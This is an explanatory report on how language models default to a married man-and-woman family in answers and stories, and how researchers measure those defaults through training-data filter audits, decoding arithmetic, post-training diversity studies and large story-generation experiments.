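# Heteronormative and exclusionary defaults in language-model answers about family: how they are measured and corrected

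## What is a narrow default in an answer about family?

People ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about marriage, children and relatives. Most of these questions omit details, such as whether a spouse is a man or a woman or whether there are any children. A model's default is what it assumes or writes when the prompt does not specify such a detail. A default about family is narrow when it fits only one kind of family, usually a married man and woman with children, and leaves out same-sex couples, single parents, unmarried couples or people without children.

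*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a catalogue of 21 risks written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, gives an example. Someone asks "What is a family?" and the model replies that it is "a man and a woman who get married and have children".

The family example in Weidinger and colleagues' paper is an illustration, and no model is on record as having written it. The introduction describes the paper's examples as fictitious, and where Weidinger and colleagues borrowed a real output, a completion about Muslims, they credited the researchers who had collected it. The family example carries no credit, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence of what any model answered in 2021 or answers now. They marked the risk as "observed" rather than "anticipated", but the cases they list in support concern other behaviour: software that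 forces the name "Max" into "he" or "she", face-recognition tools that allow for only two genders, an image cropper that favoured women's bodies over their heads, and a tendency in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to give common but false answers. These cases make it reasonable to expect a narrow answer about family, but they don't show that a model gave one.

In brackets after the example, the paper lists whom the answer misses: families that are not heteronormative (a term explained below), children born outside marriage, single-parent families and families with no children. A later, narrower version requires the child to be "blood-related", which would also exclude adoptive families and stepfamilies. The version in the abstract is looser, with a father, mother and child, and does not require the parents to be married. Because these versions exclude different people, the number of families that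 fit depends on which one is used.

The paper's only recommendation at this point is one sentence calling for a mitigation strategy and for tools to check a model against "benchmarks of 'acceptability'". The same sentence appears under toxic language, stereotypes and leaks of private data, so it is hardly a worked-out proposal for family questions. It also doesn't specify whose idea of acceptability would count. Social acceptability means how far a given group of people judge an action or statement to be acceptable, so the score may change with the group. There still seems to be no established benchmark that scores answers to family questions directly, so the evidence has to come from tests of related tasks, such as stories, translations, sentence completions and guesses about how two people are related.

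### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, and a selection rule picks one to add. The probabilities come from a first round of training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers over an enormous body of text until it predicts the next token well. If "my sister and her" comes before "husband" far more often than before "wife" in that text, the model will give "husband" a higher probability. This round produces a text predictor, which might well continue a question with another question. Post-training then turns it into an assistant by training it on example conversations and on judgements, made by people or other models, about which of several answers is better. A narrow default can come in during either round or through the selection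 rule. Weidinger and colleagues suspected the selection rule because one that always takes the most probable token never produces the second most probable.

### Exclusionary norms and heteronormativity

Weidinger and colleagues classify the family example as an exclusionary norm, a category or assumption in language that denies or leaves out people who do not fit it. Defining "family" as a married man and woman with children excludes a widower and his daughter, even if nobody has said anything against them. A smaller example, which they take from earlier work by Emily Bender and colleagues, is the phrase "women doctors", which implies that "doctor" already means a man.

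Linguists would call "women doctors" a marked phrase because it states an identity. "Doctors" is unmarked because it leaves the identity unstated, and readers usually assume the majority case. "Same-sex wedding" and "wedding" differ in the same way. Unmarked wording is fine in itself, since most sentences about weddings have no reason to mention the couple's sexes. It becomes a problem when a model takes "wedding" to mean the wedding of a man and a woman and writes the rest of its answer based on that assumption.

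Heteronormativity is the habit of treating heterosexual couples and conventional gender roles as the normal case. Vásquez, Bel-Enguix and colleagues (2022), in *HeteroCorpus*, a collection of 7,265 tweets that six annotators labelled for heteronormative language, credit the word to Warner, writing in 1991. Its meaning has spread since then, and in 2019 Marchia and Sommer split it into four kinds. Tint (2025), in *Guardrails, not Guidance*, a study of how chatbots respond to LGBTQ+ language, summarises them, and each has a counterpart in talk about family:

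- Heterosexist heteronormativity assumes that people are heterosexual. Tint's example is a sentence about how a woman who gets married will want a kind husband.
- Gendered heteronormativity assumes conventional gender roles. Advice about a sick child that expects the mother, and not the father, to leave work early would count.
- Cisnormative heteronormativity assumes that everyone's gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. Tint also puts the two-gender assumption here, with the question "Does he have a husband or wife?" It allows for a gay man, but it still offers only two genders for his spouse.
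- Hegemonic heteronormativity is the loosest of the four, and takes in the surrounding culture and institutions that feed the other kinds. A birth certificate with room for only one father is a fair example. Minkin, Braga and colleagues (2025), in *Same-Sex Parents Raising Kids*, a set of interviews with 30 gay, lesbian and bisexual parents for the Pew Research Center, spoke to a man who had to decide with his husband which of them would go on it.

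Vásquez and colleagues then combine the four kinds into a single yes-or-no label, as does Tint. This is much easier to annotate, but the label "heteronormative" doesn't show which of the four kinds a text contains, and a correction that works on one kind may do nothing for the others.

Heteronormativity also explains only part of what is wrong with the 2021 example. The definition in that example excludes a straight married couple without children and a divorced mother of two. The wider term "exclusionary norm" covers these cases.

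These norms do two kinds of harm. Allocational harm denies people a resource or an opportunity, and representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed or left out. The Pew interviews include examples of both, though caused by people rather than models. A father in his fifties told Minkin and colleagues about an insurance plan that gave $15,000 towards fertility treatment, but only with a medical diagnosis of infertility, which he and his partner could not get because neither was infertile. Whoever wrote that rule may have had no opinion about gay couples. A mother in her fifties described people at school asking her daughter whether one of her two mothers was the nanny.

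The harm from a chatbot's answer to "What is a family?" is mostly representational. It can become allocational if an organisation uses the same model to help decide, for example, who qualifies for family housing. Weidinger and colleagues also mention a "psychological tax" on people who do not fit the norm or who try to change it. Several of the Pew parents seem to have experienced this for years, since they recalled having to correct people who assumed their children had a mother and a father.

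### Four ways a default can show

A narrow default can appear in a definition, a guess about a partner, a set of stories, or the way a model handles something the user has already stated. Results from a test for one of these are not necessarily a good guide to the others.

The 2021 case is an example of a narrow definition. The user asks what a family, a marriage or a parent is, and the answer gives a definition that excludes many real ones. A reader can recognize this kind of default from a single reply.

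An assumption about an unspecified partner is harder to detect. If a user writes "my spouse" and the model replies "your husband", that one reply proves little, because any guess has to choose a gender. A tester has to run the prompt many times, with varied wording, and see which gender the model favours. The model could also decline to guess. One father told the Pew researchers how much he liked his paediatrician's office, where the staff simply asked which parent would take the lead.

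Omission from stories is visible only across many outputs. If a teacher asks for a hundred bedtime stories and every child in them has a mother and a father, no single story is objectionable. Weidinger and colleagues call this kind of bias "distributional", giving the example of a system that writes fantasy stories with male villains but never female ones. In this report, omission means that a group appears in a model's outputs less often than in a chosen comparison population. The usual measure is a representation ratio, which is the group's share of the outputs divided by its share of that population. A ratio below 1 means the group is under-represented. If lone parents head 20% of families in the comparison population and 5% of the families in the stories, the ratio is 0.25. The result depends heavily on which population the researcher chooses.

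Misreading a stated relationship is a different kind of failure because the model didn't have to guess. A woman mentions her wife, and the model treats the wife as a friend or sister, or refers to her as a husband a few messages later. This is the easiest of the four failures to score because the user has supplied the right answer. People make the same mistake, as when the girl at school explained that the supposed nanny was her mama and was then asked who her "real mom" was.

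None of these is an insult, and they need not involve a stereotype. Weidinger and colleagues put toxic language, which includes slurs and threats, and stereotypes under separate headings. A stereotype attributes a trait to a group, as when GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of the test cases in one experiment they cite. A narrow default can exclude a group without mentioning it, so a filter that looks for hostile language about gay people or single mothers would miss the 2021 answer. Narrow defaults and stereotypes can overlap, though. Advice that sends the mother home to the sick child makes an assumption about an unspecified parent and also repeats an old stereotype about women.

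### How many families fit the 2021 definition

How well "a man and a woman who get married and have children" describes a family depends heavily on what one counts. The US Census Bureau (2025) reports that 47% of American households in 2025 were married couples and that about 37% of those couples had children of their own under 18 at home, which works out to about 17% of all households. The same calculation for 1975 gives about 36%.

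The definition covers a larger share of families than of households, since 29% of households in 2025 were one person living alone, which few people would call a family. The US had 23.3 million married-couple families with children under 18 in 2025, according to FRED's *Total Families with Children under 18 Years Old with Married Couple*, a census series, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) counted 32.9 million families with children of any kind of parent. Dividing the first count by the second suggests that about 71% of families with children at home have married parents, though this is a rough estimate because the counts come from different agencies. Only 39% of all families have children at home, so married parents with children make up roughly 28% of all families.

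The share of children living with two parents fell slowly, from 80% in 1976 to 71% in 2026, according to newer Census figures reported in *American family life has changed dramatically in 50 years* (McFall, 2026).

These figures somewhat understate how many families fit the definition. They count only children under 18 who live at home, so they leave out a seventy-year-old couple with three grown-up children, even though that couple married and had children as the definition requires. The figures also count same-sex and opposite-sex spouses together, which overstates the fit, but only slightly, since Minkin and colleagues put the share of American parents who live with a same-sex spouse or partner at under 1%.

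In the UK, married couples with and without children made up 65.3% of families in 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics, and 29.5% of households were people living alone. Christian Today's *Britain has become dangerously complacent over family breakdown* cites official figures showing that 61% of homes with dependent children were married, 15% cohabiting and 23% lone-parent. The definition therefore fits most British families with children too, but by a smaller margin than in America. Same-sex marriages accounted for 0.9% of married people in England and Wales in 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Population estimates by marital status and living arrangements, England and Wales*, making them about as rare as same-sex parents are in the US.

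National averages don't show how much family structure differs between groups. *Children's Family Structure, 2025*, from the family-research centre NCFMR at Bowling Green State University, reports that 86% of Asian and 73% of White children in the US lived with two biological parents (a category that includes two adoptive parents), compared with 37% of Black children. A model that assumes this arrangement will be wrong about Black children far more often than about Asian or White children. The analysis excludes children in same-sex families because the samples were too small, so comparing a set of stories with its figures would not reveal whether the stories left those children out too.

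The comparison also has to match the question. About 17% of married same-sex households in the US had a child present in 2023, compared with 38% of married opposite-sex ones, according to the Census Bureau's *Share of U.S. Coupled Households With Children Declined in 2023*. A fair share of same-sex couples is therefore higher in stories about weddings than in stories about parents.

Statistical agencies define family more widely than a married couple with children. The Census Bureau's *Nearly Two-Thirds of U.S. Households are Family Households* (2024) counts a household as a family if at least one person is related to the householder by birth, marriage or adoption. The Office for National Statistics counts any couple, with or without children, and any lone parent who lives with a son or daughter. Two sisters who share a house are therefore a family only under the American definition, and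 an unmarried couple without children is a family only under the British one.

The 2021 sentence is a poor definition of "family", whatever the percentages, because it leaves out most families. But a model that assumes a parent's partner is of the other sex, when the partner's sex is unspecified, will be right nearly every time. The case against that default has to rest on how much the mistake harms the few people it affects, and on whether the answer needed a guess at all, rather than on how often the guess is wrong.

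## Why do language models fall back on one kind of family?

If a model wrote "husband" exactly as often as women have husbands, its default would at least match the population. Several things can make the default narrower than that: the text developers train the model on, the rule that picks each word, post-training, and perhaps a loop in which people adopt a model's habits and later models learn from what those people publish. Researchers have directly studied family content only in the filtering of training text and in the effect of a model's suggestions on people's writing. For word selection and post-training, the argument relies on arithmetic and on experiments about other subjects.

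### Training text and its filters

Writers usually call a straight couple's wedding just a "wedding", so a model trained to predict their text will associate the word with a bride and groom, even if every article was friendly to gay couples. This is probably the main reason for the default, but it is an inference, because the audits described below count names, identity words and dialects, not kinds of family.

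Developers also delete a lot of text before training, and there is some direct evidence about how this affects families. It comes from C4, a corpus built from an April 2019 snapshot of the web and used to train Google's T5 model. One filter deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, originally made to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of the corpus with and without this filter. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages but a fifth of all the text, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

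To see whom this affected, they searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each one and removal:

log [ P(mention and removal) / ( P(mention) × P(removal) ) ]

The result is above zero when the filter removes pages with that mention more often than chance would predict. Words for sexual orientation scored highest, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. "Heterosexual" was one of them, but that probably did little to reduce the amount of text about straight couples, since a page about a bride and groom hardly ever uses the word.

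Dodge and colleagues then read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The sample was small, and most of the pages in it were the kind the filter was meant to catch, but it shows that a widely used corpus lost ordinary writing about same-sex couples.

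The study doesn't show that this changed any model's answers, because it didn't compare a model trained with the list to one trained without it. The effect on defaults may be small. Suppose 2% of pages about weddings concern same-sex couples, and a filter removes only a quarter of those pages. The share drops to about 1.5%, and a bride and groom remain the most common case. I expect the loss to matter more when a user has mentioned her wife and the model has fewer examples to draw on.

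C4 is an old corpus, and newer ones are harder to check. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), the developers of Meta's Llama 3 and of FineWeb, an open corpus, removed pages from blocklisted web addresses, while the developers of Dolma, another open corpus, used classifiers trained to detect hate and sexual content. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about their filters. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention a filter for harmful training text, so outsiders can't tell whether the developers of those models removed the same kind of page.

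In the nearest recent equivalent to the C4 study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran the C4 word list and three other filters on web text from 2024. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures for women and men were 61.4% and 47.3%. Two students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, though the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed. The audit did not cover sexual orientation or family, so it supports the C4 finding only by analogy.

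Filters that select for quality may contribute more to the default than filters that remove offensive text. Quality filters score a page by its resemblance to text the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, one quality filter removed 33% of the sentences that named Western women, while the C4 word list removed 4.2%. The quality filter also removed 45% of the sentences that named Western men, so its effect on any particular group is hard to predict. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, found that a small model trained on Dolma was worse at predicting slang terms whose example sentences scored low on Dolma's quality filter. Toxicity scores had no significant relationship with how well the model predicted the terms. But slang is a poor proxy for writing about family life, since two mothers writing about school lunches may not use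 any.

### Picking the word

Suppose a woman mentions her spouse, and the model gives "husband" a probability of 0.8 and "wife" 0.2 as the next word. (The numbers are invented.) Greedy decoding, the rule Weidinger and colleagues suspected, takes the likelier word and so gives "husband" every time. Sampling instead draws a word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the draw more or less cautious. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the standard formula. If p(w) is the model's probability for word w and t is the temperature, the adjusted probability is

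q(w) = p(w)^(1/t) / Σ p(v)^(1/t)

where the sum runs over every word v the model could choose. At temperature 1 nothing changes. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 0.68, gives 0.941 and 0.059.

| Rule | "Husband" in 1,000 outputs | "Wife" in 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1,000 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 941 | 59 |
| Temperature 1 | 800 | 200 |
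| Temperature 2 | 667 | 333 |

The sampled rows show expected counts, and the counts from a real run would vary around them. A quicker way to calculate them is to raise the odds to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature. Odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1 at temperature 0.5 and 2 to 1 at temperature 2.

A probability of 0.2 for "wife" is well above the real rate in England and Wales, where about 1% of married people are in same-sex marriages. With 0.99 for "husband" and 0.01 for "wife", sampling at temperature 1 produces "wife" about ten times in 1,000 outputs, which roughly matches the population. At temperature 0.5, it produces "wife" about once in 10,000. Another common setting, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most probable words whose probabilities together reach a chosen total, often 95%. "Husband" reaches that total alone, so even a model that had learned the population's proportions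 exactly would never output "wife" under this setting, even at temperature 1.

Each word also affects the ones after it. Once "your husband" is in the reply, "he" becomes far more probable than "she" in the next sentence, so one sampled word can determine which kind of family the whole answer assumes.

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, measured how much variety models lose this way. They tested three families of open models whose training text is available: OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They took openings of three to five tokens from that text, had each model write the next two to four, and compared the results with the original continuations. Their measure can be read as an effective number of distinguishable continuations. For OLMo, this number was 339 in the training text, 219 under greedy decoding and 297 under plain sampling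 at the model's own probabilities. Across the three families, greedy decoding reduced this number by 31–35% and plain sampling by 8–12%.

The second figure is more surprising because plain sampling follows the model's probabilities without further favoring likely words. Those probabilities were already somewhat narrower than the text the models had learned from. But the fragments were very short and came from general text, so the experiment can't show whether the missing continuations included unusual families.

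### Post-training

Post-training can cause mode collapse, in which a model concentrates its outputs on the most common patterns and loses the rarer ones. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that this amplifies any bias in the training text, because the patterns that survive are the majority's. This could happen with families if developers train a model to imitate example answers in which nearly all the parents are a mother and a father. The model would learn that pattern along with the helpful tone.

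In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) give the most detailed evidence on when variety disappears. They used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released the versions saved after each stage of training. They gave 13 versions the same prompts from 15 tasks, collected 16 answers to each prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

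The ordinary assistant version lost 38% of the original model's variety when it was trained on example answers. Preference training, which makes a chosen answer more probable and a rejected one less so, removed another 23% of the original variety. A final round of reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check, removed 5%, leaving 34%. A version built to reason before answering lost 62% in the first stage and ended with 38%. Versions that skipped both the example answers and the preference training kept 93% on average but were much less accurate.

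Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the cause is where the example answers came from. The reasoning version learned from the outputs of only two other models, while the assistant version learned from a broader mix. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the assistant version started from the reasoning version's first stage instead of from the original model.

The results for creative writing are the most relevant to family stories. Sixteen stories from the original model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for sixteen stories from either finished version. The vocabulary became more varied during the same training, so a reader who looked only at the wording might think the stories had become more diverse. An AI judge preferred the finished versions' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, which helps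 explain why developers accept the loss of variety. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions about values, similar to "What is a family?", both finished versions kept only about 22% of the original variety.

A model's answers can become less varied simply because fewer of them are wrong. On one programming test, less than 10% of the decline in variety was narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from eliminating wrong ones. This doesn't excuse a loss of variety in stories about families, because a bedtime story about a widower and his son isn't an error. However, Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't identify which perspectives a model has lost. The missing stories might be ones with two fathers, or they might differ in ways unrelated to family, such as including dragons.

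*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports a similar drop in a simpler test, which compared original models with their official assistant versions on stories beginning "Once upon a time". The assistants' stories were substantially less varied, even when the assistants were asked to brainstorm first or to write several different stories at once. This makes it less likely that the narrowing is just an effect of asking for one story at a time. Larger assistants generally did worse than smaller ones.

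Raising the temperature recovers some of the variety. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that outputs became more varied at higher settings in tests at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Karouzos and colleagues found that the original Olmo 3 lost 11% of its variety on average when they switched from its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1, to the settings they used throughout, which include a temperature of 0.6. The reasoning version lost far more, 62%, in its first stage of training. This suggests that training affects variety more than the settings do, but they did not directly test whether raising the temperature of a finished version restores its variety.

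The formula suggests that raising the temperature can't fully restore the lost variety. Suppose post-training changes the probabilities in the earlier example from 0.8 for "husband" and 0.2 for "wife" to 0.989 and 0.01, with the last 0.001 spread evenly over a hundred words that make no sense in the sentence. Getting back to four husbands for every wife takes a temperature of about 3.3. The hundred nonsense words then come up about 70% of the time, because a higher temperature raises the probability of every unlikely word, not just "wife". Rios-Sialer cites earlier work in which a higher temperature added incoherence faster than novelty. A later section covers other ways of restoring variety.

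None of these experiments measured how often models describe each kind of family. Rios-Sialer found a strong heterosexual default in love stories about a nurse, but only in one model that had already been post-trained, so we can't tell from that result how much of the default came from post-training and how much from earlier causes.

### Do people pick up the model's defaults?

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues raised the worry of value lock-in, in which a model learns the norms of one period and keeps reproducing them after society has changed. The dates of the training text give this some support. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92% of C4's pages were written between 2011 and 2019, so some predate June 2015, when same-sex marriage became legal throughout the United States. But the fixed date of the training text seems to me the weaker part of the worry, because developers can train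 new models on newer text and now often do.

People publish text written with a model's help, and later models learn from it, which creates a feedback loop. Rios-Sialer argues that if models offer too little variety, people will gradually become less able to imagine alternatives, through many narrowings that each look small. This claim about homogenised discourse has not yet been tested by measurement for families.

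There is good evidence from other research for parts of the loop. Machine-written text gets into training corpora. The largest source in C4, for example, was Google's patent site, which includes machine translations of foreign patents. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study in which repeated training on model-generated text made rare patterns gradually disappear. One good experiment has also tested whether people take up a model's suggestions when they write about a couple.

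Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, asked people to write short stories on their phones and analysed the work of 414 of them. For 340 participants, the keyboard suggested up to three possible next words, like an ordinary phone keyboard. The other 74 got no suggestions. One of the seven stories opened with "Sherry was happy to be marrying" or "Joe was happy to be marrying", which the participant had to continue. The suggestions came from Llama 2, a 2023 model, which the experimenters had instructed to give Sherry or Joe either a male or a female partner, so the model's own default played little part. A second model labelled the partner's gender in the finished stories, and its labels matched those of human annotators well.

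The table shows the share of stories that were about a same-sex couple, calculated from the published ratios. It excludes the roughly one in ten stories that never made the partner's gender clear.

| Story | No suggestions | Opposite-sex suggestions | Same-sex suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherry's wedding | 15% | 11% | 41% |
| Joe's wedding | 8% | 8% | 25% |

Baumler and Daumé found that same-sex suggestions led to more female partners and fewer male ones in stories about Sherry. Both changes were statistically significant, with effect sizes of 0.50 and 0.55 in Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. A value of 0.5 conventionally counts as medium. Stories about Joe also shifted toward same-sex couples (0.36 and 0.46), but these changes were not significant. Participants rejected words that would have given Joe a husband more often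 than words that would have given Sherry a wife. Even when every relevant suggestion was for a same-sex couple, most stories were about a straight one.

The result for opposite-sex suggestions matters more for the loop, since a model with a narrow default would offer those. People who wrote without suggestions already produced mostly straight couples, and a keyboard that suggested straight couples made no significant difference, with effects no larger than about 0.12. So there is no sign here that a heteronormative model makes people's writing more heteronormative.

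I wouldn't rely too heavily on that finding. The published test statistics imply that only 44 unaided stories were about Sherry and 29 about Joe, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Single-word suggestions are also a weak form of help compared with a chatbot that can write a whole wedding speech. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions shifted writers' opinions more. They also cite a study in which Indian authors who wrote with a Western-centred model described their own festivals in more generic or exoticised terms, which is much closer to what we would expect from the loop.

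The experiment also had each participant write about one wedding on one occasion, so it could not test lock-in, the claim that a model's suggestions keep people's writing from changing as their habits shift. A model that suggests what people would have written anyway does no visible harm until they would have written something different, and detecting that would require following writers for years.

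## What family do models assume when the user does not say?

The obvious way to find a model's default would be to ask it "What is a family?" several hundred times and note whom the answers leave out. The closest direct tests are easier for a model to pass because they name the family in the question.

Mombian's *What Does ChatGPT Know About LGBTQ Families?* (2023) prints ChatGPT's full answers to six requests from a columnist on LGBTQ parenting. ChatGPT did well on tone but worse on facts. It said that the children of LGBTQ parents do just as well as other children, described the legal and social obstacles their parents face, and recommended suitable picture books. But of the six resources it offered to transgender men who want to get pregnant, one website does not seem to exist, and one organisation is based in Nigeria and has nothing for transgender parents.

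In 2023, ChatGPT could write warmly about two mothers when the user mentioned them, but that doesn't show what family it assumed when the user didn't. The closest its answers come to defining family is in a story about a boy whose two mothers tell him that families "come in all shapes and sizes" and that love and support matter most. This is a broad view of family, but the request had already specified two mothers.

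*Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth*, a review of earlier research, describes other small tests with the same limit. In one, ChatGPT 3.5 answered 11 questions about LGBTQ+ health and rights. About 80% of the answers were affirming and none was openly negative, though the quality varied by topic. In another, researchers asked two versions of ChatGPT about a possible HIV infection on behalf of 14 identities, and the newer version was more likely to acknowledge the stigma that lesbian, gay and transgender users face. A model could pass all of these tests and still define a family as a married man and woman with children. To detect that default, a tester has to leave the type of family out of the prompt and see what the model adds. Researchers have mostly done this with stories.

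### Couples in half a million stories

Between August and November 2023, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words for *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024). The stories came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Developers have since replaced all five models, so the results describe older models. The team wrote 100 prompts about school, work and relationships, and ran each one 1,000 times on each model at its ordinary consumer settings. Every prompt described the characters as American, and none gave their gender, race or sexual orientation.

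Sixteen of the prompts were about romantic partners. In eight neutral prompts, two partners go on a date, shop, do chores, split their finances or move to a new city. In the other eight, one partner pays for, teaches or instructs the other. None mentions a wedding or a child, so the study measures only one part of the family default, the assumption that a couple is a man and a woman. It does not cover assumptions about single parents or people without children.

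There were too many stories for people to read, so the team trained a version of GPT-3.5 on 150 hand-labelled examples to pick out the words that refer to each character, such as "she", "Mr" or "wife". They then matched those words against lists for female, male and non-binary characters. On 4,600 stories that the team had labelled by hand, 98.0% of the gender references the model extracted were correct, and it found 97.0% of those present. Before this training it had found only 80.4%, partly because it confused singular and plural "they".

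From these labels the team calculated the representation ratio for each type of couple:

R = p(type of couple in the stories) / p*(type of couple in the comparison population)

*Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, the team's later and fuller write-up, reports the ratios for each model. Those for Claude 2.0 imply that about 54 of the some 11,050 couples it wrote about were two women, or 0.49%. The comparison figure was 1.75%, so Claude 2.0 wrote about such couples a little over a quarter as often as the comparison would predict (0.49 / 1.75 = 0.28).

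The next table gives the same calculation for all five models. The counts are worked out from the published ratios, which stand in brackets.

| Model | Couples classified | Two women | Two men | Share that were a man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6,025 | 42 (0.40) | 15 (0.14) | 97.7% |
| GPT-4 | 9,007 | 24 (0.15) | 41 (0.26) | 99.2% |
| Claude 2.0 | 11,053 | 54 (0.28) | 17 (0.09) | 99.3% |
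| Llama 2 | 3,506 | 32 (0.52) | 20 (0.33) | 97.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 5,986 | 6 (0.06) | 7 (0.07) | 99.1% |

(The totals for GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 exceed 8,000, the most that eight neutral prompts could supply, so they presumably include stories from other prompts.)

In every model's output, fewer than 3% of couples were anything other than a man and a woman. Across the five models, the median ratio of a couple type's share of the output to its share of the comparison population was 0.28 for two women, 0.14 for two men and 0.04 for two non-binary partners. The ratio for a man and a woman was between 1.03 and 1.05. It could not exceed 1.06, even for a model that wrote only about such couples, because they already made up 94.4% of the comparison population. For a large majority, the plain percentage is therefore more informative than the ratio.

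The smaller counts are uncertain. If the labelling model got one partner's gender wrong in 1% of GPT-3.5's stories, it would make about 60 errors, more than the 57 same-sex couples it found. But nearly all the couples were a man and a woman, so most such errors would turn a straight couple into a same-sex one, and the true number of same-sex couples would be even lower. The non-binary counts are the least reliable. GPT-3.5 paired a woman with a non-binary partner 1.6 times as often as the comparison predicted, which is the opposite of omission, but the labelling model could have produced this result by misreading "they" as one partner in a few dozen stories where it meant the couple.

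Reading gender from pronouns also misses some identities, and better labelling would not fix this. A bisexual woman with a husband looks straight, and a transgender man whom the story calls "he" looks the same as a cisgender man. Shieh and colleagues therefore also searched all 500,000 stories for identity words. They found nine stories that described someone as gay, three that described someone as transgender, and none that described someone as lesbian or bisexual.

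The method could not classify a couple when the story used no gendered words for one of the partners, so it left those couples out. Llama 2 wrote at least 8,000 stories about couples, but the count includes only 3,506, less than half. Some of the missing stories may be labelling failures, but others may be about an Alex and a Sam with no pronouns, which a reader could take to be about any couple. If so, the method excludes the stories that assume least about the couple and measures the default only in the rest.

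The prompts about unequal partners also revealed a default about gender roles. In 66.4% of 14,282 stories about a man and a woman with unequal finances, the man was in the stronger position. The prompts had asked only for "an American person" who pays, so the models chose that person's gender. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, a 2025 study of how models divide parental duties, cites a similar finding by UNESCO that models linked women with home, children and marriage, and men with business and income.

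### Why one story proves nothing

If a model matched the team's comparison population exactly, 3.5% of its couples would be two women or two men. It would still write about some other couple, almost always a man and a woman, in more than 96 of every 100 love stories. A screenshot of one straight love story therefore doesn't show whether the model is biased.

The rarer a group is in a model's stories, the more stories a tester needs to detect it. If a model writes about same-sex couples at a true rate of r, the chance that none appear in n independent stories is (1 − r)^n. This chance falls below 5% after 85 stories if the rate is 3.5%, and after 299 if it is 1%. Estimating the rate, rather than just showing that it is above zero, takes thousands of stories, which is why the team ran each prompt 1,000 times.

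### What would a fair share be?

Shieh and colleagues derived the comparison figure of 1.75% for two women from a survey of individuals, not a count of couples. In the 2021 Household Pulse Survey, the US Census Bureau asked adults about their sexual orientation. Of those who answered, 88.3% chose straight, 3.3% gay or lesbian and 1.9% "something else". The team dropped people who were bisexual or unsure, because pronouns can't identify a bisexual character, and rescaled the rest to 94.4%, 3.5% and 2.0%. They split the 3.5% evenly between couples of two women and couples of two men, and the 2.0% evenly among the three pairings that include a non-binary partner.

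That last step is a stretch, since "something else" was an answer about orientation and tells us little about whether anyone in the couple is non-binary. The larger problem is that the survey counts people, whether or not they have a partner. The picture changes a good deal if one instead uses the Office for National Statistics' figure of 0.9% for married people in England and Wales:

| Model | Same-sex share of couples | Ratio against 3.5% | Ratio against 0.9% |
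|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95% | 0.27 | 1.05 |
| GPT-4 | 0.72% | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.64% | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 | 1.48% | 0.42 | 1.65 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.22% | 0.06 | 0.24 |

Compared with the survey, all five models wrote about fewer than half as many same-sex couples as expected. Compared with British marriages, GPT-3.5 wrote about roughly the right number, Llama 2 wrote about too many, and only PaLM 2 fell far short. Neither standard suits the prompts well. The survey may set the expected number too high because it includes single people. British marriages probably set it too low because the stories were about American partners who go on dates, and many such couples are young and unmarried.

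Population figures may be the wrong baseline for fiction, since writers don't choose their characters to match them. Models could instead be compared with human writers. In Baumler and Daumé's phone-keyboard experiment, people who wrote without suggestions made the couple same-sex in 8% of the stories about Joe and 15% of those about Sherry. Those shares are several times higher than any the five models produced, though the sample was small and people who sign up for a writing study may not be typical authors.

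Under a standard of equal shares, the proportion of same-sex couples depends on how one draws the categories. With two categories, "same-sex" and "different-sex", half the couples should be same-sex. With three (two women, two men, and a man and a woman), two thirds should be. With the study's six pairings, a man and a woman would appear in one story out of six. Few people would want that from a model that writes thousands of stories, though a teacher who asks for six stories about six kinds of family might.

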